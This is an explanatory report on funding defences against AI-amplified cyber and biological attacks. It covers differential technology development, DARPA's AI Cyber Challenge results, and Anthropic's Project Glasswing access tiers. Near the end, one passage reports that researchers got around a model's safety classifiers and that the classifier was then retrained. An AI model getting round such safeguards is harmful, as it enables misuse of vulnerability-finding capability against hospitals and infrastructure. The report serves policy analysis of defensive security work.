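# Defensive technologies against AI-amplified cyber and biological attacks, and how Europe could fund them

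## What makes a technology favour the defender

Defensive technologies make attacks harder, rarer or less damaging. In cyber security they include software updates that close flaws, encryption, and programs that watch a network for intruders. In biology they include vaccines, air filters, disease surveillance and checks on who orders synthetic DNA. Artificial intelligence has made choosing among them more urgent, because a model that helps a security team or a vaccine laboratory may also help someone break into a hospital's computers or build a pathogen. European governments must decide which defences to fund and how quickly.

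Analysts use a term from military studies, the offence-defence balance, to compare what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to prevent it. To break into a computer system, an intruder needs only one vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use, while the defender has to find and fix every flaw that matters on every machine. In biology, the imbalance comes from replication. A contagious virus copies itself after a single release, while the society under attack must pay for tests, hospital beds and vaccines for millions of people.

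A defence-favouring technology is one that, once widely used, helps defenders more than attackers. For example, the sandbox in a modern web browser runs web pages in a sealed compartment. An attacker who finds a flaw in the code that reads the page needs another flaw to reach the rest of the computer, and the sandbox does not help attackers carry out their own attacks. Similarly, indoor air filters remove airborne viruses of any origin and cannot be used to spread them. Many tools are harder to classify. A program that searches code for flaws helps whoever runs it, so it is dual use, meaning it can be used for both protection and harm.

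### Speeding up defence selectively

Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* traces the idea of deliberately favouring defence to the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states and taught cities under attack how to defend themselves.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its modern form in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that somebody will probably build a banned technology if it has large commercial potential and needs no rare materials or big factories. With the worst weapons, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But governments can still influence the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom called for differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. For biotechnology,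 that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Sandberg's survey of past bans mostly supports the premise. Bans held where a technology needed large and visible facilities, where few people wanted it, or where one authority made the decision. They failed for cheap things that people could copy, such as the encryption software that the US government tried to keep from spreading in the 1990s. Software is among the easiest things to copy, and benchtop machines that make DNA are making biology easier to copy too.

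*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) made the idea usable for research funders. It recommends considering a whole portfolio of technologies and advancing those that reduce risk. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself (a lock on a nuclear warhead), defensive technologies limit its harm without modifying it (a seat belt), and substitutes deliver the same benefit with less danger (solar power in place of coal). The approach works only if somebody can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives. The paper concludes that both are sometimes possible.

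It is sometimes possible to foresee how a technology will be used and to influence when it arrives, though the record is better on timing. Sandberg recalls that Soviet censors in the 1960s let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated the book and used it for the stealth bomber. The price of solar panels, by contrast, has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total volume shipped, so after ten doublings a panel costs about 11% of its original price. Early buyers, many of them with subsidies, made panels cheaper for later buyers. Air filters or DNA sequencers could plausibly follow a similar curve, but one-off work, such as rewriting an old program for a power station, probably could not.

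Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, made the idea political in a 2023 essay. He wanted a path between unrestrained development and government control of AI, and called it d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Defensive Accelerationism*, for defence, democracy, decentralisation or differential development. Buterin restated his position in *d/acc* (January 2025), calling for technologies that shift the balance towards defence without handing more power to central authorities. He argues that democratic and decentralised societies do best where defence is easy, and that where attack is easy, people live with either a constant risk of catastrophe or a protector who never gives up power.

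That condition on power separates d/acc from Bostrom's earlier idea. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies to pursue vigorously because it makes rules easier to enforce, whereas Buterin thinks a central authority could itself be a source of danger. The condition would allow a network of privacy-protecting air sensors but rule out a state camera in every room, even if the cameras caught more bioterrorists.

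The objection to the 2023 essay that Buterin found most compelling was that if AI that outperforms humans is only a few years away, there isn't time to build all the defensive technologies, so somebody also has to slow down the dangerous ones. Buterin largely accepts this in the 2025 text and proposes legal liability for harm done with AI, including liability for the owners of equipment that an AI system hijacks, which would give them a reason to secure it. If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support a mechanism that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one to two years. Buterin considers both measures stopgaps, because what runs on a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

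Researchers in a related area assume that dangerous capabilities will spread and study how to limit the damage. In 2024, Jamie Bernardi and colleagues called this societal adaptation to advanced AI, and sorted the measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. If a ransomware gang targeted a hospital, prosecuting the gang would count as avoidance, patching the hospital's computers as defence, and keeping offline backups as remedy. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, similarly urges organisations to design their systems as if an intruder were already inside. It expects open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, to match the abilities of the best current models within 9 to 12 months, which gives defenders a rough deadline.

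*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about defensive technologies because they would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction that AI puts within reach, and some future weapons may be much easier to build than to stop. This argument is hard to rebut if the plan is to rely on defence alone while powerful AI spreads freely. It has less force against the claim that better-patched hospital software and cleaner air reduce expected harm. Funders should still consider that attackers choose where to strike, so a strong defence in one field makes neglected fields more attractive targets.

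### How AI raises the cyber and biological risks

In cyber security, AI has reduced the work of finding flaws faster than the work of fixing them. ENISA describes the gap between the discovery of a vulnerability and its use in an attack as shrinking from years to months and now, potentially, to hours or minutes. One company told the agency that it had catalogued about 80 vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026. After it began using tools built on frontier models, the most capable AI models at the time, the count rose to about 500 a day. This is one unnamed firm's account, but it shows that the bottleneck has moved to remediation, which includes confirming a flaw, writing a patch, testing it and installing it everywhere.

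Professional Security's *EU Threat Landscape*, which summarises ENISA's review of incidents in 2025, reports that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI, though often in a supporting role.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) argue that AI could help design new pathogens and that it removes bottlenecks, so one motivated person might accomplish what used to take a team of experts with substantial resources. This is a projection from what models can do. Nobody has a daily count of attempted bioweapons to compare with the count of software flaws, so the case for biological defence rests more on how bad an attack could be than on how often anyone tries.

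### Four questions to ask of any defensive tool

Sandberg's conditions for success, together with ENISA's account of where defence gets stuck, suggest four practical tests:

1. Does the tool help attackers too?
2. Who must adopt it?
3. How long does adoption take?
4. Does it work against unknown threats?

Defensive technologies can help attackers in unexpected ways. When a software patch is released, an attacker can compare the software before and after the update to work out what the flaw was, which leaves anyone who has not yet installed the patch worse off than before. In biology, researchers have proposed vaccines that spread by themselves through wild animal populations. These would be cheap, but a bioweapon maker also wants to learn how to engineer a virus to spread. Sandberg prefers vaccines with a non-viral means of delivery, which could achieve the same end with less risk.

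Adoption depends on how many people have to act and whether they want to. A browser maker can give all its users a sandbox in one update. Patches have to be installed by each organisation, and ENISA expects small firms, which are short of money and skills, to lag behind large ones. Even an order to adopt a technology may fail if the people who must use it object. In the 1960s the United States began fitting electronic locks to its nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use. The military resented the locks, the work ran years late, and Sandberg cites an account that officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

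Partial adoption of defences also usually gives more protection against epidemics than against cyberattacks. An epidemic shrinks once each infected person infects, on average, fewer than one other. Suppose a virus starts at three new infections per case, filters halve transmission, and masks cut what remains by 40%. Each case then leads to 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 new infections, so the outbreak dies away, which also protects people who took no precautions. In a computer network, an intruder can still enter through the one machine that nobody patched.

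Defenders also have little time to respond. ENISA cites industry research in which attackers turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack within 15 minutes. Many organisations send each change to a committee for approval, which takes longer than that. Automatic patching would be quicker, but updates sometimes break the systems they are supposed to protect. Legislation is much slower. The EU's NIS2 directive requires safeguards in critical sectors, but some member states have still not written it into national law two years after it began to apply, according to Infobae's *Los electrodomésticos inteligentes, bajo amenaza* (2026). The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will apply in full only from December 2027.

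A defence that works from a list of known threats protects only against what is on the list. Early antivirus programs had this weakness, and so does a DNA supplier that compares orders with a catalogue of dangerous pathogens. Sandberg argues that screening will have to go further. Sandboxes and air filters don't need a list. Air filters are pathogen-agnostic, meaning that they work against many pathogens, including new ones. Generality matters more as AI makes new threats easier to create, but general defences can protect less well than specific ones. An air filter only lowers the dose of virus that people breathe in, while a vaccine matched to the virus can prevent most severe illness.

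### Why markets underpay, and where EU money comes from

A firm that filters the air in its offices pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose the filters cost €100 per worker, save the firm €60 in sick leave, and save families, commuters and hospitals another €200. The firm doesn't buy them, although society as a whole would gain €160 per worker. Economists call the €200 a positive externality. The extreme case is a public good, which nobody can be stopped from using and which one person can use without leaving less for others. Bostrom classed the reduction of existential risk as a *global* public good and wanted countries to share the cost.

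Open-source software already has this problem. Companies everywhere build on free components, but few pay the people who maintain them. According to ENISA, the maintainers of curl, a free tool for transferring data, closed its vulnerability disclosure programme in January 2026 because they could not keep up with AI-generated reports. Such reports have since improved, so the same few people have more real flaws to fix.

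Public funding also has weaknesses. Buterin concedes that governments have used public goods as an excuse for heavy-handed planning, and that grants often go to insiders or to whatever sounds virtuous. People are also poor judges of scale. In a study he cites, respondents offered roughly $80 to save 2,000 birds, and about the same to save 20,000 or 200,000. Caution also applies to forecasts made for funders. *Europe's blind spots*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), applies differential technology development to EU spending and estimates that ten technologies could save 220,000 lives a year in the EU, mostly by preventing pandemics. CFG calls the figures indicative, and they assume that all ten technologies receive proper support and reach full scale.

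Having several funders is one protection against bad judgement. Sandberg points out that a useful project needs only one backer to get started. If each of the EU's 27 member states had an independent one-in-ten chance of funding it, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9²⁷, or about 94%. By the same arithmetic, having more funders also makes a dangerous project more likely to find a backer. And a single backer that can pay for an invention can seldom get it adopted across Europe.

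In the EU, different budgets pay for these two stages. The seven-year EU budget, officially the multiannual financial framework, sets limits on EU spending. The current one runs from 2021 to 2027, and governments are negotiating the next. It includes Horizon Europe, which funds research, mostly through competitive calls for proposals, and Digital Europe, a much smaller programme that funds the deployment of digital tools, including security tools, in companies and public bodies. National budgets pay for most of the rest, from hospitals and police to national cyber agencies. The United Kingdom takes part in Horizon Europe as an associated country and otherwise relies on its own budget. A defensive tool developed with a European research grant can therefore still need a separate spending decision in each country before hospitals or ministries there install it.

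## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: systems that find and patch flaws

From 2023 to 2025 DARPA, the US defence department's agency for high-risk research, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to automate remediation, the stage where ENISA sees defenders getting stuck. The contest paid teams to build cyber reasoning systems, which are programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA's one earlier contest for such systems, held between 2014 and 2016, tested them on simplified programs. The AI Cyber Challenge tested them on real open-source projects and let teams use large language models.

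The volunteers who maintain such projects had reason to want patches as well as flaw reports. The maintainers of FFmpeg, a free video-processing tool, criticised Google for sending them valid flaw reports without patches (Chin, Kim and colleagues, *OSS-CRS*, 2026).

### One flaw, from crash to patch

A free software library that opens pictures might set aside memory based on the size listed in each picture file, then copy in all the file's image data without checking that it fits. If a file lists a small size but contains a lot of data, the extra data will overwrite whatever is next in memory, and an attacker may be able to use that to take over the program.

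A cyber reasoning system would typically find this flaw with a fuzzer, a tool that repeatedly runs a program on slightly altered inputs. The fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new parts of the code and alters it again. Random changes work badly on complicated formats because the program immediately rejects most of the resulting files. Language models helped with this. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied the code of all seven finalists and found that six used a model to produce starting inputs, usually by having it write a short script that generates valid files. Five also had a model work out from the source code which input would trigger a flaw.

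Next, the system confirms the failure. An overflow can pass unnoticed, so the system builds the library with a sanitizer, extra code that stops the program when it touches memory it shouldn't. The file that triggers the stop is the proof of vulnerability. The system reruns the file to check that the crash repeats, then compares the crash with earlier ones, because a single flaw can cause hundreds of crashes. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's technical report, gives a count of 1,003 proofs in the team's system logs, of which 118 passed verification.

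A language model then receives the crash report and the relevant source code, and proposes a patch. For the picture library, it might add a line that rejects any file with more data than its stated size allows. The system applies the patch, rebuilds the library and opens the malicious file again. If nothing crashes, it runs the project's own tests to see whether ordinary pictures still open. If either check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.

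These checks can miss a bad patch. If the model had made the library refuse all large pictures, the crash would have gone away, and the tests would still have passed unless one of them used a large picture. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues ran coding agents on a contest flaw in libavif, a real image library, one patch stopped the crash but produced wrong colours at edges.

### Prizes, points and conditions

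Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal. DARPA (2024) named the best seven in August 2024 at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, and each won $2 million. By then ARPA-H, DARPA's counterpart for health research, had joined the challenge and added to the prize money. The scored final began in late June 2025, and the seven systems ran for about 143 hours with nobody able to intervene. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. DARPA announced the winners that August: Team Atlanta ($4 million), Trail of Bits ($3 million) and Theori ($1.5 million). Kim and colleagues put the total prize money at $29.5 million.

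The organisers drew the tasks from 24 open-source projects, among them curl and the network analyser Wireshark, and planted flaws in most of them. They wrote most of the flaws themselves, basing them on old ones, so that the answers could not have been in any language model's training data. In 32 of the 48 scored tasks, the system was given a recent change to the code and had to look for flaws in it. In the other 16, a flaw could be anywhere in the project.

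The points reflected how much of a maintainer's time each result would save. A correct patch earned 3 to 6 points, a proof of vulnerability 1 or 2, and a correct verdict on another tool's warning at most 1. Teams could gain up to 7 more points by linking these into one report on a flaw, or lose up to 7 if the links were wrong. Last-minute submissions earned half as much as immediate ones. Teams also lost points for inaccuracy, but only a few unless their system was wrong very often. A system that was right half the time lost 6% of its points for the task, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. Both penalties equal the error rate raised to the fourth power. After the final, people checked the patches by hand.

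Teams had to publish their systems as open source to get their money, according to Kathleen Fisher, then head of DARPA's information office, in the podcast episode DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025).

### What the finalists found, together and separately

The final covered about 54 million lines of code. The finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to the updated version of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA's text gives the 68% as a share of the flaws found, but 43 out of 54 would be 80%. DARPA first announced rates of 77% and 61%, which CyberScoop and other outlets reported. Those rates were based on a count of 70 planted flaws, which the organisers later corrected to 63. In the semifinal, teams had found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

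These percentages describe all the finalists together, counting a flaw as found if any of the seven systems found it. Single systems did worse. Kim and colleagues credit their own with 43 out of 70, coincidentally also 61%. That count probably includes some real flaws that nobody planted, because the 28 they credit to the fourth-placed team include six that the team's own paper, *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, describes as previously unknown. The best single system therefore found at most 43 of the 63 planted flaws, or 68%.

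In the table below, the numbers of flaws found and the spending figures come from Kim and colleagues. The scores and the accuracy rates used for the patch counts come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Team | Score | Flaws found | Correct patches / submitted | Spending in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 / 37 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 / 24 | $39,600 |
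| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 / 63 | $31,800 |
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 / 60 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 / 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 / 4 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 / 3 | $7,800 |

Reliability explains much of the ranking. The team 42-b3yond-6ug found almost as many flaws as the winner but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code. Trail of Bits and Theori scored well early on but less well later, probably because one Wireshark task needed about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that used only standard techniques, but used them reliably, would have finished in the top three.

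The finalists also found real flaws. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, with patches for 11. CyberScoop reports that the systems patched 11 of the 12 flaws in Java code and none of the six in C. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws in ten projects, with patches for 12.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, which Fisher specified meant per *successful* task. This is not the cost per repaired flaw, because the seven teams spent about $355,000 in the final, enough for more than 2,300 tasks at that price and far more than the number of flaws. Dividing the total by the 43 planted flaws that the teams patched gives about $8,300 per flaw, although several teams often paid to fix the same one. Team Atlanta spent about $3,300 per correct patch and Theori about $1,600. These figures cover finding the flaws as well as fixing them, but leave out wages and two years of development.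 They are still low compared with the largest bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which DARPA says can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### What planted flaws can measure

Nobody knows how many flaws remain in a real program, so nobody can calculate what share a tool misses. The contest's organisers could calculate a percentage because they had planted the flaws and knew how many there were.

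But many of the planted flaws were easy. When Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing without a language model, it found 34 of the 63. Two coding agents from 2025, given the crashes, correctly patched 31 and 33. A few flaws were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", as in hacking games, and could be fixed by deleting them. Years of fuzzing have probably removed most of the easy flaws from well-tested software such as curl, so a system that finds 68% of the flaws planted in such software may find a much smaller share of the real ones.

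The contest also covered only flaws in C or Java code that cause a crash, a hang or another failure that software can detect. The systems needed a harness, a small program that feeds test inputs into the code, and five tasks without one didn't count towards the score. Such systems would probably miss a serious flaw in a hospital website that lets one patient see another's records, because it doesn't cause a crash.

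With the help of language models, six of the finalists each found between 7 and 16 planted flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. Of the 22 such flaws, 15 were in tasks that showed the system a recent change to the code, so checking new code before release is a promising first use.

### The systems after the contest

All seven finalists published their code. More than half a year later, Chin and colleagues found that the systems were still largely unusable outside their original teams. They depended on the contest's cloud set-up, which no longer existed, and the winner's system needed more than 20 virtual machines. Users also couldn't combine one team's fuzzer with another's patching tool without rebuilding part of the system. Exceptions included a version of Trail of Bits' system that runs on a laptop.

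Chin and colleagues built OSS-CRS, a free framework for running these systems on a single machine, and moved the main flaw-finding parts of the winner's system onto it. Moving each part took between one and just over four working days. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body within the Linux Foundation, took on the framework in April 2026. Counts of the flaws it has found vary. The March 2026 paper lists 10 new flaws in 8 projects, while Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, reports 25 in 16 projects. In August, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) presented 7 in 6 projects. By then they had moved components from every finalist's system onto the framework. All these counts are small compared with the hundreds of flaws a day that one company described to ENISA.

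Maintainers also need time to respond. Of the 10 flaws in the March paper, they had fixed three and confirmed one, and they had not yet replied to the reports of the other six. DARPA's average of 45 minutes to submit a patch excludes this wait and the time hospitals and utilities then take to install the update.

Publishing the systems helps attackers too, because a proof of vulnerability is a useful starting point for an attack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people could adapt the systems to produce attacks automatically, but argue that defenders can use them to find and patch flaws first. That argument depends on defenders adopting the tools quickly. DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million to encourage adoption. Each finalist can receive up to $200,000, paid in steps of $10,000. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) reports that teams get the money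 only if they show they have deployed their technology in critical infrastructure projects.

### Automated patching in 2026

General-purpose coding agents have since become better at patching. Team Atlanta, which won the challenge, tested ten combinations of agent and model on 63 crashes from the final (*Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, 2026). The best combination correctly patched about 71% of them, according to Vaughan's *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem* (2026). The better of the two agents that Zhang and colleagues tested had managed 52%, even with three runs per flaw. Upgrading the model made more difference than changing the agent software.

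Some of that improvement may come from memorisation, since DARPA had published the contest's flaws by then. In September 2026, Shen, Li and colleagues released PatchBench, which tests for this problem. According to Vaughan's (2026) summary of the results in *PatchBench*, about one in four of the agents' fixes reproduced a patch that the software's developers had already written. Checking only whether the crash had gone away overstated success by a factor of 1.83 on average. At that rate, a tool that appears to fix 55 flaws out of 100 fixes about 30.

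Automatic checks still miss many wrong patches. Diecks reports that the OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand and found that 20 to 40% were wrong despite passing every automatic check. In the contest, 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong. Combining several agents and choosing the most promising patch reduces the error rate, but a person still has to review the result.

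Companies now use such tools on a much larger scale. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two Chrome releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. One AI agent proposed patches, another chose among them, and others wrote tests. A developer then reviewed the result. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, notes that Google did not publish how many fixes failed or broke something else. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* reports that OpenAI's Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases by June 2026, with over 500,000 findings marked as fixed. OpenAI also founded Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits and others to pay researchers who help open-source maintainers fix bugs. More than 30 projects had signed up, including curl.

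These successors are easier to use than the contest's systems, but defenders have less control over them. Anyone can download a finalist's code, although most finalists' systems need a commercial language model to run. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to verified defenders. In November it announced GPT-6 Cyber, which is also for finding and patching flaws. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) describes the new model's guardrails against misuse as stricter. Anthropic also restricts access in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders built around the model Claude Mythos.

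### What the prize money bought

A grant committee in 2023 would have had to choose an approach before anyone knew which would work. Fisher recalls that experts were sceptical of AI and expected traditional program analysis to win. The contest let teams try different approaches, then tested their systems on the same hidden flaws. One of the smallest teams, which had AI write over 90% of its code, came fourth. Ordinary grants seldom produce such a direct comparison or such a detailed record of what failed. The contest also attracted donations from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which each gave $350,000 in model credits for the final.

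Open-source publication was also valuable, but a grant could have required it. The contest was itself partly a grant, because the seven finalists received a total of $14 million a year before the final and could use it to keep working.

The contest rewarded performance in one final, on cloud machines the organisers paid for, so teams had little reason to build something a volunteer maintainer could run the following year. Zhang and colleagues suggest planning adoption with open-source communities from the start and adding a track with tight limits on computing power. The EU, which plans a Grand Challenge modelled on DARPA's, could do both. It could also hold back part of the prize until maintainers have accepted the patches and users have installed them.

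## Project Glasswing: giving defenders the strongest models first

The AI Cyber Challenge published its systems for anyone to use, including attackers. In April 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, instead gave only a chosen group of defenders access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic judged the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

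Glasswing is a form of structured access, which means giving a restricted model only to vetted users, on set conditions. It is meant to give the chosen defenders time to search their own software, fix the flaws and send out updates before attackers get equally capable models. Anthropic expected other developers to build such models within months, and feared that some would reach criminals. An attacker who later got one would find fewer flaws left to use.

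Suppose defenders have a nine-month head start. If they find a flaw in the first month and every hospital installs the patch by the eighth, attackers who later get an equally strong model can't use that flaw against the hospitals. If some hospitals don't install the patch until a year after the head start began, attackers have three months to break into them. Finding a flaw without fixing it achieves very little, and software that nobody in the programme searches stays as vulnerable as before.

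Anthropic also hopes that once the old flaws are gone, developers can use such models to check new code before they release it, which could give defenders a permanent advantage.

### From chosen partners to tiers of access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It also donated $4 million in cash to open-source security: $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

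The model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had been in FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. For most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

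A week later Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block risky requests). Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of defenders, initially through Glasswing.

Since October, security teams have been able to apply for access themselves. The table shows the three tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Glasswing's members move to the highest tier.

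| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised mock attacks | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

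OpenAI adopted a similar policy after its chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed Anthropic's restrictions as "fear-based marketing". According to The Machine Herald's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber to Vetted Defenders* (2026), an AI-written news report, OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber on May 7 through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI's scheme was for vetted security teams from the start, whereas Glasswing began with organisations that Anthropic picked for the importance of their software. Anthropic's tiers have since made the two schemes more alike. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools, and so who has an edge in the security business.

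### How many flaws defenders have fixed

In the first weeks, Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Anthropic has given no totals for how many of these flaws the partners confirmed or patched, or how many of the patches were installed. Individual partners' results are more informative. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Firefox normally updates itself, so those fixes probably reached most users quickly.

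Anthropic has published much more about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22, the model had listed 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed 1,587 (91%) as real, but only 1,094 (62%) as high or critical. The model was therefore usually right that a flaw existed but less reliable about its severity. If the partners' total relies on the model's ratings, a similar correction would reduce 10,000 serious flaws to about 6,200.

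Few of the open-source flaws have patches. The May figures in the table come from Anthropic's update and a mailing-list post by Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026), which tracks flaws of every severity. These figures include flaws found by other Claude models.

| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
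|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic stopped sending reports. This estimate is rough because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and some of the 3,225 reports it sent without an independent check may be wrong. Maintainers also have good reason to leave some minor flaws for later.

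In May Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches: it was probably undercounting them, maintainers were overloaded, and most reports were less than 90 days old, the usual time allowed before a flaw becomes public. The last explanation no longer applies to the early reports. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by May 22, 967 of those flaws would still have been open in November, more than five months later. Overload is a better explanation, since some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

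Companies fix their own code much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for businesses, customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. They could assign paid staff to the work and did not have to persuade a volunteer to accept each fix.

Nobody has published a count of installed patches, which is the most important missing figure because machines stay exposed until they are patched. Anthropic's dashboard covers fixes that maintainers have released, and the company warns that users may not have installed them.

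Critics have also questioned the findings themselves. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic expected people to trust results it would not release. The security firm VulnCheck noticed that the public list of fixed flaws stayed at 27 for nearly three weeks after the dashboard opened.

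Anthropic replies that publishing details before users have updated would help attackers, so it first posts a hash of each finding, a short fingerprint computed from the details. Nobody can reconstruct the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and see whether it matches. A match proves that Anthropic hasn't altered the description since posting the hash, but not that the flaw is serious. By November, though, the dashboard also listed more than 90 public CVE records, the standard entries for known flaws, which outsiders can check.

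The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. This supports Anthropic's claim about the model's overall ability, though the simulations tested only attack. Mozilla's result is more relevant to what Schneier disputed, but it compares different versions of Firefox and may reflect extra effort as well as a better model.

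### Europe gets access five months later

No EU institution was among the first users. The British institute was the only body outside the United States on the April list, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). After weeks of talks, Anthropic offered access to ENISA in late May, and the European Commission confirmed the offer on June 1.

The two sides still had to agree on terms, including what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return. Some outlets nevertheless wrote as if ENISA already had the model. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* (2026) cited Bloomberg's sources, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited the *Financial Times*.

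On June 12, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those working for Anthropic in the United States. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

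The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the method had exposed only a few simple flaws, which other public models could also find. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and considered both very strong.

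On June 26 the US government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that there were about 100. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Fable 5 returned worldwide, but Glasswing's foreign partners had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed their access with the government.

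The Commission announced on September 10 that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA would not get, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the British institute had not received it either. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

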